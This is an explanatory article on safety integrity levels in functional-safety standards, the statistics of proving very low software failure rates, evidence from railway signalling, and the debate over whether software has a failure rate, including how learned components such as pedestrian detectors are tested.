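# Safety integrity levels, software failure rates and the evidence offered for machine learning

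## How safety integrity levels tie risk to development effort

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. The grades come from IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition between 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. Engineers use the grades in chemical plants, on railways and in factory machinery, and makers of cars and aircraft use similar ones. A function with a higher grade must fail less often, and its developers must do more, and stricter, specification, design, review, testing and documentation, together called development rigor.

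A safety integrity level sets both a target for failures and the development work required. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a relay or a valve from the records of many identical parts. Software developers can seldom measure a very low failure rate before the software goes into use, and people often treat the level to which a team developed the software as a failure-rate proxy, a stand-in for a rate that nobody has measured. Some machine learning developers reject this proxy and offer measured performance instead.

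Three different claims tend to be confused in the argument that follows: that an integrity level does not imply a failure rate, that software has no failure rate at all, and that measured performance makes integrity levels unnecessary. Someone can believe that a level implies no failure rate and still want to keep the levels.

### Safety functions and how they fail

A safety function is a specific action that keeps a risk at an accepted level. In its overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. A separate requirement sets how dependably the function must work. In this example, it must cut the risk by a factor of 150, which puts it at SIL 2. Engineers use a hazard analysis to work out what could go wrong and what action is needed. They then set the required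 dependability through a risk assessment, based on how often the failure would happen and how severe it would be.

Many safety measures are not safety functions in this sense. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity Within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guidance note for railways, compares two ways to protect an electric motor whose windings might overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the power is a safety function because it has to respond correctly to an input at the right moment. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not a safety function, because it doesn't have to respond to anything. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, ranks designing out the hazard above using safety functions.

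Failures of a safety function are either random or systematic. Random hardware failures come from wear or physical chance, as when a contact welds shut or a capacitor dries out. Nobody can tell which relay will fail next, but observing ten thousand relays in service for a year gives a decent estimate of the failure rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or code. Nothing breaks or wears out, as Abbott Risk Consulting puts it, and the failure repeats whenever the same conditions do. An identical spare therefore protects against a worn relay but not a faulty program, because both copies of the program fail at the same moment.

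Software does not wear out. Suppose that a programmer gave the valve controller a number format too small for high pressures. Every copy of the program then misreads those pressures every time, and its millionth run is no more tired than its first. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, accordingly counts all software faults as systematic, and so do the standards. (The conditions that expose a fault can still turn up at unpredictable times, which is where the separate dispute over software failure rates begins.)

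SILs exist largely because of this second kind of failure. According to an IEC overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures. They added up the failure rates of components, often using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. This method leaves out design mistakes. The overview also cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The study traced 44% of them to specification, 15% to design and implementation and 6% to installation and commissioning, so about two thirds of the failures were in place before the system entered service and cannot be explained by wear. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, and operation and maintenance for 15%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery,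 so the percentages should not be generalized far.

### From a risk to a level

IEC 61508 assigns each level a range of tolerable failure on each of two scales. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, such as steering, the measure is the dangerous failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour that could lead to harm.

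| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction (rarely used functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The upper edge of SIL 3 is one failure in a thousand demands on one scale and one in ten million hours on the other. These limits match for a function that faces about one demand a year, since it would fail about once in a thousand years and a year has roughly 10,000 hours. The conversion does not work at other demand rates, so Abbott Risk Consulting considers a SIL quoted without its scale meaningless, dangerous or both. Only dangerous failures count. A shutdown system that trips for no reason may be expensive, but the trip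 does not count against the band unless it puts someone at risk.

Take a plant in which a hazardous overpressure arises 0.1 times a year, that is, once in ten years. The owner and the regulator will tolerate 0.00005 harmful events a year, one in 20,000 years. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the frequency of the hazard gives the share of demands on which the protection may fail:

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

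The function may fail on one demand in 2,000. That lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the function needs SIL 3.

Other protection can lower the SIL required. If the designers add a mechanical relief valve that stops nine overpressures in ten, the electronic function has to handle only 0.01 a year. It may then fail on 0.005 of demands, and SIL 2 is enough. These figures assume independence, a condition that Redmill stresses for calculations of this type. If one frozen pipe can both cause the overpressure and stop the sensor from detecting it, the division gives a reassuring figure that bears little relation to the plant's actual risk.

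SIL 4 is rare outside the railways. Abbott Risk Consulting observes that most other industries would redesign or abandon a process that needed so much added protection.

Road vehicles have their own version. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 for cars, grades hazards by an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A at the bottom to D at the top. Here engineers make three judgments in place of the division. They take a malfunction in a driving situation and rate:

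- the severity of the injuries, from S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal);
- the exposure, meaning how commonly the situation arises, from E1 (very seldom) to E4 (on almost every drive);
- the controllability, from C1 (nearly any driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (few could).

The standard gives the result in a lookup table, which anyone can reproduce by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety process. Loss of braking on all four wheels is rated S3/E4/C3 because it could kill, braking is part of every drive, and the driver can do little about it. The total is 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. A hazard rated S1/E4/C2 arises just as often, but it would cause light or moderate injuries and most drivers could avoid them. Its total is 7, which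 gives ASIL A. If the same hazard arose only in somewhat less common situations, rated E3, the total would be 6 and it would be labelled QM.

None of this uses a failure rate, and ISO 26262 offers no conversion between ASILs and SILs, although trade literature often pairs ASIL D with SIL 3. Britain's Motor Industry Software Reliability Association was more open about why it left out numbers in an older scheme for cars. Its 1994 guideline graded vehicle software by controllability alone and described the levels in words, with "extremely improbable" for the highest. According to Redmill, the association recognized that nobody could measure low software failure rates with confidence.

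Aviation uses a design assurance level (DAL), which depends on how severe a failure would be. The levels run from E, the lowest, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic for the aircraft. Because there are so many schemes, a grade means little without the name of its standard.

### What a higher level adds to the software work

Once a function has its level, the software inherits it, and the level determines which methods the developers should use. The standards set this out in tables. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in the software part of the 2011 edition, each with a mark for every ASIL. One of its tables covers how a software architecture should handle errors:

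| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

The mark ++ means "highly recommended", + means "recommended", and o means "no recommendation" for or against. A static recovery mechanism is a fixed procedure for returning to a correct state after an error. Graceful degradation means the software provides a reduced service when something fails. Independent parallel redundancy means a separate channel does the same job. This is expensive, and the table makes no recommendation for or against it below ASIL C. A higher ASIL strengthens the recommendation for some methods, but two of the rows are the same at every level.

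IEC 61508 has similar tables, with the marks HR (highly recommended), R (recommended) and a dash, plus NR for methods it advises against. The railway standards derived from it sometimes add M, for mandatory. A team may leave out a highly recommended method, but as Abbott Risk Consulting explains, it then has to justify the omission.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a set of templates for assessing software against IEC 61508, goes through the standard requirement by requirement. Even at SIL 1, the assessor expects a development plan, control over versions and changes, a reviewed specification in which each safety requirement traces back to a requirement on the whole system, and a validation plan with pass and fail criteria set in advance. Redmill calls the SIL 1 demands basic sound engineering practice. Higher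 levels keep all of these demands and add others.

Structured English may be enough for the specification at SIL 1 and 2. Under the templates, a SIL 3 specification should use semi-formal methods, such as state diagrams with precisely defined symbols, and should link system requirements and software requirements in both directions. At SIL 4 the standard highly recommends formal methods, in which developers write the requirements as mathematics and can prove properties of them.

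From SIL 3 upward, the assessor also wants evidence that the team used a design tool that can check the design, for example by running a model of it through a program that searches for states in which two processes interfere with each other. The software should also detect and diagnose its own faults. SIL 4 adds diverse programming, where developers write the same function in different ways so that one mistake is less likely to make every version fail. It also adds assertions, which are checks in the running code that a supposedly impossible condition has not occurred.

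At higher SILs, testing relies less on judgment and more on measurement. An informative annex of the standard, which the templates reproduce, defines three grades of rigor. R1 has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as when an experienced tester tries what seems sensible. R2 has criteria that can give high confidence, such as the share of the code that the tests exercised. R3 requires systematic reasoning that a property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest grade available for SIL 4.

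Some coverage measures are stricter than others. Suppose a program shuts a plant down if the pressure is high and the valve is closed, or if someone presses the stop button. Branch coverage requires tests to produce each outcome of the decision at least once, so two tests are enough. Modified condition/decision coverage, which developers use for some software at higher integrity levels, requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. That takes at least four tests, and they would detect a program in which the valve condition had no effect.

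Higher SILs also call for more formal review and more independent assessment. When developers review their own requirements, a colleague's reading is likely to be enough at SIL 1, and the templates suggest formal inspections at higher levels. For the assessment, an independent person is enough at SIL 1. SIL 2 calls for an independent person, or a separate department if the design is complex or the team lacks experience with anything similar. SIL 3 calls for a separate department or, in the same circumstances, a separate organization. SIL 4 always calls for a separate organization.

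### Why grade the effort at all

Redmill explains that rigor costs money, so someone has to decide how much of it each job deserves. He draws the process as a bow tie, in which a wide risk assessment narrows to a single safety integrity level at the knot, and that level opens out into a whole development process. This directs limited effort to where a failure would do the most harm.

Abbott Risk Consulting finds that the alternative, making everything as safe as possible, has drawbacks besides expense. Monitoring circuits and software can have faults and shut down a system that was working properly. Every later change means repeating the assurance work, which delays improvements to functions that have no bearing on safety. When a railway signalling system fails safe, staff may have to move the trains under manual rules, which are less safe than the signals.

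The rules on shared software have a similar effect. When one program performs functions of different levels, IEC 61508 requires developers to treat all of it as belonging to the highest level unless they can show that the parts are independent. A controller with one SIL 3 function and twenty convenience features therefore needs SIL 3 work throughout, unless the developers can convince an assessor that the SIL 3 function is isolated from the rest. Most teams prefer to isolate it, so the critical part ends up small, simple and easier to check.

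This process relies on judgment throughout. The methods chosen for each level reflect what experienced people thought a reasonable claim would need, as Redmill openly acknowledges. He also points out that the SIL is only a convenient shorthand, since one could go straight from a required failure rate to a list of methods. SILs can direct effort without exact bands, as long as the ranking of hazards is roughly right and the extra methods remove mistakes.

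The evidence that a function has reached its level differs for hardware and software. Abbott Risk Consulting describes a train door interlock that had to meet SIL 4. For the hardware, the engineers used a fault tree to show that the rate of random failures was no higher than 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. For the embedded software, they selected processes and techniques from the railway software standard, EN 50128, and gave evidence that competent people had followed them. They did not calculate a failure rate for the software. Both kinds of evidence then go into the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

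The hardware half of a safety integrity level is an estimate of how often failures will occur, but the software half, which carries the same label, is a record of what people did during development. At the higher levels, turning that record into an estimate would take more hours of testing than is feasible. Abbott Risk Consulting therefore warns railway engineers that they may use the table of bands to find the level for a tolerable failure rate, but should not use it to infer a failure rate from a level.

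### How a learned component is trained and tested

Everything so far assumes that somebody wrote the software as explicit rules. A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from fitting a model to data. The usual example is a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody has managed to write rules that identify every pedestrian from pixels, whatever their clothing or posture, so developers train a model on example images instead.

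They collect a large number of images, and people label each one with the right answer. The model is a mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and in a modern neural network there are millions of them or more. During training, a program runs images through the model, compares its answers with the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over. (This is supervised learning. In reinforcement learning the model adjusts to a reward for its actions instead of to labeled answers.)

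The developers keep two sets of images out of training. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training, and they should leave the test set untouched until the end. A model can overfit, which means it picks up accidental details of its training images and does very well on them but badly on anything new. Only images that played no part in training or in choosing a version give an unbiased estimate of how the model will do on new ones.

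Suppose the test set holds 10,000 images and the detector gets 100 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 1%, and if the images are a random sample of what the detector will encounter, the true rate is probably between about 0.8% and 1.2%. Developers of conventional safety software seldom have a measurement like this. But it is a rate of mistakes per image, not of dangerous failures per hour, and it counts missing a child the same as mistaking a lamppost for a person.

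That estimate depends heavily on how well the test set represents the system's operational profile, which is the set of inputs and conditions the system meets in use, with their frequencies. Distribution shift occurs when the data for training or testing differ from what the component meets in use, as when a detector trained and tested on summer streets is used in snow. The interval from 0.8% to 1.2% accounts only for random sampling error.

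Salay and colleagues point out that the situations that matter most for safety are often rare, so even a representative data set contains few of them. If 20 of 10,000 test images show a person lying in the road, missing all 20 raises a detector's overall error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

Salay and colleagues conclude that a system designer has to assume a learned component will sometimes be wrong, since it seldom gets even its own test data entirely right. They add that training can produce a different model each time, even from the same data, and more so when the data change. Two versions with similar scores may differ widely inside, so it is hard to apply an earlier safety assessment to the new one. For example, a team that retrains its detector to handle snow has to test it on summer streets again.

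## The case for using development rigor where a failure rate cannot be shown

A pedestrian detector that gets one image in a hundred wrong will make about 100 errors on a test set of 10,000 images, which is enough for a fair estimate of its error rate. A controller at SIL 4 may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. Its developers would very probably see no dangerous failures in a year of running it, even if its failure rate were a thousand times that limit.

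When testing cannot show that software fails rarely enough, the conventional response is to control its development. The argument for this starts with a calculation of how much testing would be needed.

### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose that a safety function has an unknown probability p of failing on each demand, and that the demands are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. The function survives one demand with probability 1−p and n demands in a row with probability (1−p)ⁿ. After n demands without a failure, the testers can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run too unlikely. If α is the chance of error they accept (0.05 for 95% confidence), they can rule out p when

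(1−p)ⁿ ≤ α

For small p, the logarithm of 1−p is very close to −p, which gives

n ≈ −ln(α) ÷ p

The numerator is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. So it takes about 3,000 demands without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more testing, but making p ten times smaller takes ten times as much.

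For a function in continuous use, testing is measured in hours instead of demands. If dangerous failures occur at a steady rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the failure-free time needed is −ln(α) ÷ λ. At the upper limit of SIL 4, one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, this is about 300 million hours. One unit running day and night would need some 34,000 years. Ten thousand units would need about three and a half years, but few manufacturers can run that many prototypes before sales begin.

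Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508 has a table of this kind for judging existing software by its operating history. Nobody has to follow the annex. It offers only "initial guidelines", meant for people competent in statistics, as exida's *Determining Software Safety*, a consultancy's guide to it, points out. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the failure-free history it requires:

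| SIL | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁵ |

All but one of these figures match the formula if p or λ is the strict end of each band. For SIL 4, the strict end is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so the table requires 3 billion hours, although 300 million would be enough to place a system in the band.

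The exception is the last figure in the SIL 1 row, which is 460,000 hours in the table but 4.6 million by the formula. The table's figure must be wrong, because it would mean that 99% confidence requires fewer hours of operation than 95% confidence. The error could be in the standard or in the copy. By the formula, 460,000 failure-free hours support the SIL 1 claim with only about 37% confidence.

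Functions that rarely have to act need much less testing. If testers can trigger a shutdown function once a minute, one test rig can complete 300,000 demands in about seven months. For continuous control, the same row of the table requires about 340,000 years of testing on one unit. So the claim that testing cannot show the failure rate is strong for steering or flight control but much weaker for a simple trip function, as long as the test demands resemble the real ones.

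Daniels and Tudor point out that even when a test is feasible, the testers must start again after a single failure. They must also start again after any change to the software, unless they can justify keeping the earlier data. The result holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same operational profile. Daniels and Tudor also reject the assumption that every run has the same chance of failure, an objection that belongs to the dispute over whether software has a failure rate.

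### Attempts to shorten the test

In 1993 two pairs of researchers looked for ways around these numbers and found none that helped with very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli remark that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

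Testers normally fix each bug they find, so the program improves during testing. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target allows about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The curve reaches that level after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug appears so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates all assume that the curve still holds that far beyond the data.

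Another approach is diverse programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote decides between their outputs. Suppose three versions each fail on one run in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. At one run a second, that is roughly one system failure in 100 million hours, and reaching that rate would take very little testing.

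Separately written versions of a program may not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that a weaker dependence could go unnoticed. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

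Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit from a different direction. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no idea of the rate, the chance that a program with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing is

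t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. Any confidence beyond what the test provides has to come from what the observer already believed about the program before the test.

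A good development method might be a source of that prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much confidence a method's past successes can justify. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n+1) ÷ (n+2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, leaving a one in twelve chance that the next system falls short. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row. Each success has to be a system that actually reached the required failure rate, and hardly anyone has such records.

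So their argument counts against relying on rigor alone as well as against relying on testing. They write that guidelines on good practice provide far less assurance than is needed, and they would prefer designs that do not depend on such reliable software. British nuclear guidance of the time, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection.

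### What developers can control instead

An aircraft maker has to decide whether the software is fit to fly before the first passengers board. By then it can know what the developers did and found, but not the failure rate. The best argument for rigor is that developers can use review and analysis to examine rare conditions without waiting for them to occur in a test.

Years of running at ordinary pressures would not expose the fault in the valve controller whose number format is too small for high pressures. A reviewer who compares the range of each variable with the range of the sensor could find it in an afternoon, and a tool that checks for overflow could also find it. Faults that rarely cause errors are also common. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

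Some evidence suggests that rigorous development leaves fewer faults in software. Ladkin wrote in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) that good practice at the time meant fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. Praxis, a company that documented its rigorous methods in the scientific literature, did better, with 0.22 per 1,000 lines on a helicopter landing system (about six defects in 27,000 lines) and 0.04 on a smart card project (about four in 100,000). But these defect counts don't establish a failure rate, because one defect in code that runs every second can do more harm than ten in code that rarely runs.

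Ladkin also distinguishes between kinds of rigor. He finds that mathematical methods demonstrably remove whole classes of error, whereas he says nobody has shown a reliable correlation between following a general process model, such as the Capability Maturity Model, and product quality. His article is a two-decade-old opinion piece, but the distinction matters here because integrity levels call for both specific techniques and an orderly process.

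More rigor does not always mean more work. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which people checked six car functions containing 48 planted errors. The trial compared human review, a commercial design checker and a tool based on formal methods that Tudor's company makes. All three found every planted error. The formal tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and in one case it cut the time from 52 hours to 10. Planted errors are a poor guide to the mistakes that nobody thinks of, so the trial is better evidence about checking time than about safety.

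Daniels and Tudor's main evidence is the safety record of airliners. Software developers have followed the aviation guidance DO-178B, or its successor DO-178C, for nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. They report that nobody has attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software developed under this guidance incorrectly implementing its requirements.

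The last few words exclude accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements called for and pushed the nose fully down after a sensor failed. The record is good evidence that rigorous developers turn requirements into code correctly, but not that the requirements are right, and Daniels and Tudor themselves call requirements the weak link.

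### What a level claims

RTCA, the American body that publishes DO-178C, warns against reading its software levels as failure rates. Developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted by Daniels and Tudor), and safety assessors cannot use the levels as they would hardware failure rates. RTCA also declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because it had no confidence in the results of the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini quote much the same reasoning from a 1992 draft of DO-178B.

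Under the railway standards, engineers calculate a rate only for random failures, as with the train door interlock, but the standards print target rates next to the safety integrity levels. Short (2019) observes in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that buyers therefore tacitly expect the whole system, including its software, to fail no more often than the figure in the table.

Short mentions that the railway software standard, EN 50128, has the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. This makes the expectation hard to defend, because identical software work cannot produce a tenfold difference in failure rates.

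Redmill argues that following the development process for a SIL does not show that the system has that SIL. In an example from Hamilton and Rees, a supplier reasons that because the customer required a certain SIL and the team followed the process for it, the system has that SIL. The supplier may conclude only that the team produced the appropriate evidence and that an assessor confirmed it had followed the process. This increases confidence in the software but usually falls short of showing that the system has met its target.

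Redmill also describes the opposite mistake, in which some suppliers calculate or estimate a product's rate of dangerous failures and call it "SIL 2" without following the SIL 2 process. A buyer comparing two SIL 2 products may therefore be comparing one product's development record with the other's estimated failure rate.

His other objections concern what a single grade leaves out:

- A failure is dangerous only in some particular use, so it makes little sense to speak of "a SIL 3 pump" without saying what the pump is for. Software that was safe in one system may be unsafe in another that needs the same level.
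- The grade concerns how often a function fails and not how quickly it recovers. Redmill mentions an air traffic control system that lost power for a moment and took about an hour to return to service.
- It gives no hint of how the software is most likely to fail, or which failures would be worst. He recommends separate studies to find out.

He also cites Lindsay and McDermid, who complained that the standards of the 1990s gave little guidance on assessing whether a system had reached its safety integrity level.

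These objections imply only that the level does not reveal software's failure rate, not that software has none. They also do not favor replacing the level with measured performance, since anyone who offers a measured rate faces the same 300 million hours.

### The record of SIL 4 railway equipment

If enough equipment runs for long enough, its failure rate can be measured, even if nobody could show it beforehand. Short, a retired railway engineer, tried to find out whether SIL 4 signalling had run for long enough to measure its failure rate. He counted the operating hours of onboard units for the European train control system ERTMS and of interlockings, which stop signallers from setting conflicting routes.

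| Equipment | Basis for the estimate | Operating hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERTMS onboard units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | About 750 by 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | Over 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | About 400 by 2014 | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. To avoid concluding that the rate was zero, he assumed one accident, which gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is not a very cautious assumption. Under the failure-free formula, 710 million hours without an accident give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, but only about 63% confidence that it is below Short's figure.

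A SIL, however, sets a target for unsafe failures, and most of those do not cause an accident. Short found almost no published data on them, so he estimated their number by analogy with trains that pass a red signal. Britain had just over 200 potentially dangerous cases a year between 1992 and 2001, which led to four accidents in all, or about one per 500 cases. He assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident and rounded the accident rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. This gave between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the band for SIL 2.

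That does not show that the equipment performs at SIL 2. The figure assumes one accident, though none happened, and multiplies it by a ratio from a different kind of event, so the true rate could be far lower. The analogy is also doubtful, because a driver who passes a red signal may notice and brake, whereas one who sees a false green has no reason to. If false greens lead to accidents more often, each accident implies fewer unsafe failures, and the estimate is too high.

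The counts of equipment are also rough. Short took most of them from manufacturers' data sheets and assumed that installations had grown steadily. He estimated the number of LockTrac L90 interlockings from the number of signals, assuming 50 signals per interlocking. For ERTMS, he used only a third of the calculated hours because the figure covered vehicles under contract, some of which might not yet have been running, and because trains do not run all day.

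The largest gap is in data on failures. Suppliers and railways log failures but seldom publish the logs, and a signal that briefly shows a false green when nobody is watching leaves no record. The European Union's railway agency reported just under 500 unsafe signalling failures a year from 2011 to 2015, but did not separate electronic equipment from the rest. Short knew of "two or three" in electronic systems from first-hand accounts, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service.

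Short then guessed at what fuller data might show. If the true number of interlocking hours were double his count and each interlocking had 25 remote terminals and 25 axle counters (which detect trains on a section of track), the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is just outside the SIL 4 band, or at its edge when rounded to 10⁻⁸. He calls this a conjecture that needs more data.

Even if fuller data put the equipment well inside the SIL 4 band, it would be hard to credit the standards, because the first SSI interlocking entered service in 1985 and the first Elektra in 1989, before the railway standards existed. Short replies that the standards only codified what good engineers were already doing, and that some of those engineers helped to write the standards. That is plausible, but it makes the equipment's record evidence for a tradition of careful engineering, and the graded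 requirements are only one part of that tradition.

Other features of the equipment could explain a low failure rate equally well. Littlewood and Strigini say that high reliability is more believable when a design is simple or makes only small changes to a trusted one, and signalling engineers have worked on the same basic task for generations. Separating the effect of rigor from these features would require a comparison with equipment that does the same job but was developed less rigorously. Short's study covers only SIL 4 and has no such comparison.

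Railways could accumulate enough operating hours to compare interlockings developed with more and less rigor, but no railway is going to let a supplier use less rigor on half its interlockings for the comparison. If one group failed unsafely once in 100 million hours and the other once in 10 million, 300 million hours of each would produce about three failures and 30 failures respectively, a difference most observers would see. Researchers can compare methods on less critical software, where failures are frequent enough to count, but Butler and Finelli warn that the results may not carry over to systems that almost never fail.

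## The dispute over whether software has a failure rate

The formula for failure-free testing and Short's estimates for railway signalling both assume that software has a failure rate to measure. Daniels and Tudor think this assumption is usually wrong. Their paper appeared in January 2022 in the first issue of the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, which published two replies later that year. The dispute matters in practice because companies are pressing aviation regulators to accept off-the-shelf and open-source software on the grounds that it has run for years without trouble, even if it wasn't developed to a safety standard. Daniels and Tudor think the statistics behind such claims make people overconfident.

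### Deterministic programs and unpredictable inputs

Some engineers say it makes no sense to speak of a program's chance of failing, because a program that gets the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees that programs behave this way but argues that it still makes sense to speak of their chance of failing. Inputs arrive unpredictably, so nobody knows when a program will next meet the circumstances that make it fail.

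Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, turn this into a definition. For each possible input, the program's answer is either right or wrong, and it never changes. The operational profile gives each input a probability. The probability of failure on demand is then the total probability of all the inputs that the program gets wrong:

p = Σ P(d), summed over every input d with a wrong answer

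The valve controller misreads very high pressures. If one demand in 5,000 brings such a pressure, the controller's probability of failure on demand is 0.0002, even though its code is deterministic. In a plant where such pressures are ten times as common, the same code has a probability of failure on demand of 0.002.

Jones (2022), in *Two Preprints*, objects that a model based on tossing a single coin is too simple, because a realistic system contains many faults, each with its own chance of being triggered. But those chances combine into a single probability of failure. If one fault affects one demand in 1,000, another affects one in 10,000 and they never overlap, the program fails on 11 demands in 10,000. As long as the profile stays the same and the demands are independent, every demand has that same chance of failure.

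In the 2015 thread, Tudor objected that the environment is random and the software is not. Littlewood replied that this was exactly his point and asked whether they now agreed. Tudor (2015) still disagreed, answering that software isn't random and therefore has no "reliability".

The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about words. Tudor is right that code has a failure rate only for a given use. The same is true of a relay, whose failure rate depends on the load, the temperature and how often it switches, yet nobody concludes that relays have no failure rate.

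### Memory between runs

Daniels and Tudor make a better objection in their 2022 paper. Many reliability models treat software runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each end in success or failure. The chance of success is the same in every trial, whatever happened before. Daniels and Tudor accept that a run either succeeds or fails, but they say the chance of success is seldom constant.

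Their first example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on each run. The counter can only hold numbers up to 65,535, so the program runs correctly 65,535 times, and on the next run the counter wraps around to zero and the output is wrong. By the formula for failure-free testing, the 65,535 correct runs give 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than one run in about 22,000, even though it is certain to fail on the next run.

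Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never say what counts as a trial. He says a trial has a defined starting state, an input that calls for action, and an output. If the software resets all its memory before each trial, the counter never gets near its limit. If it does not reset, earlier runs affect later ones, so the runs are not a Bernoulli process and the formula does not apply.

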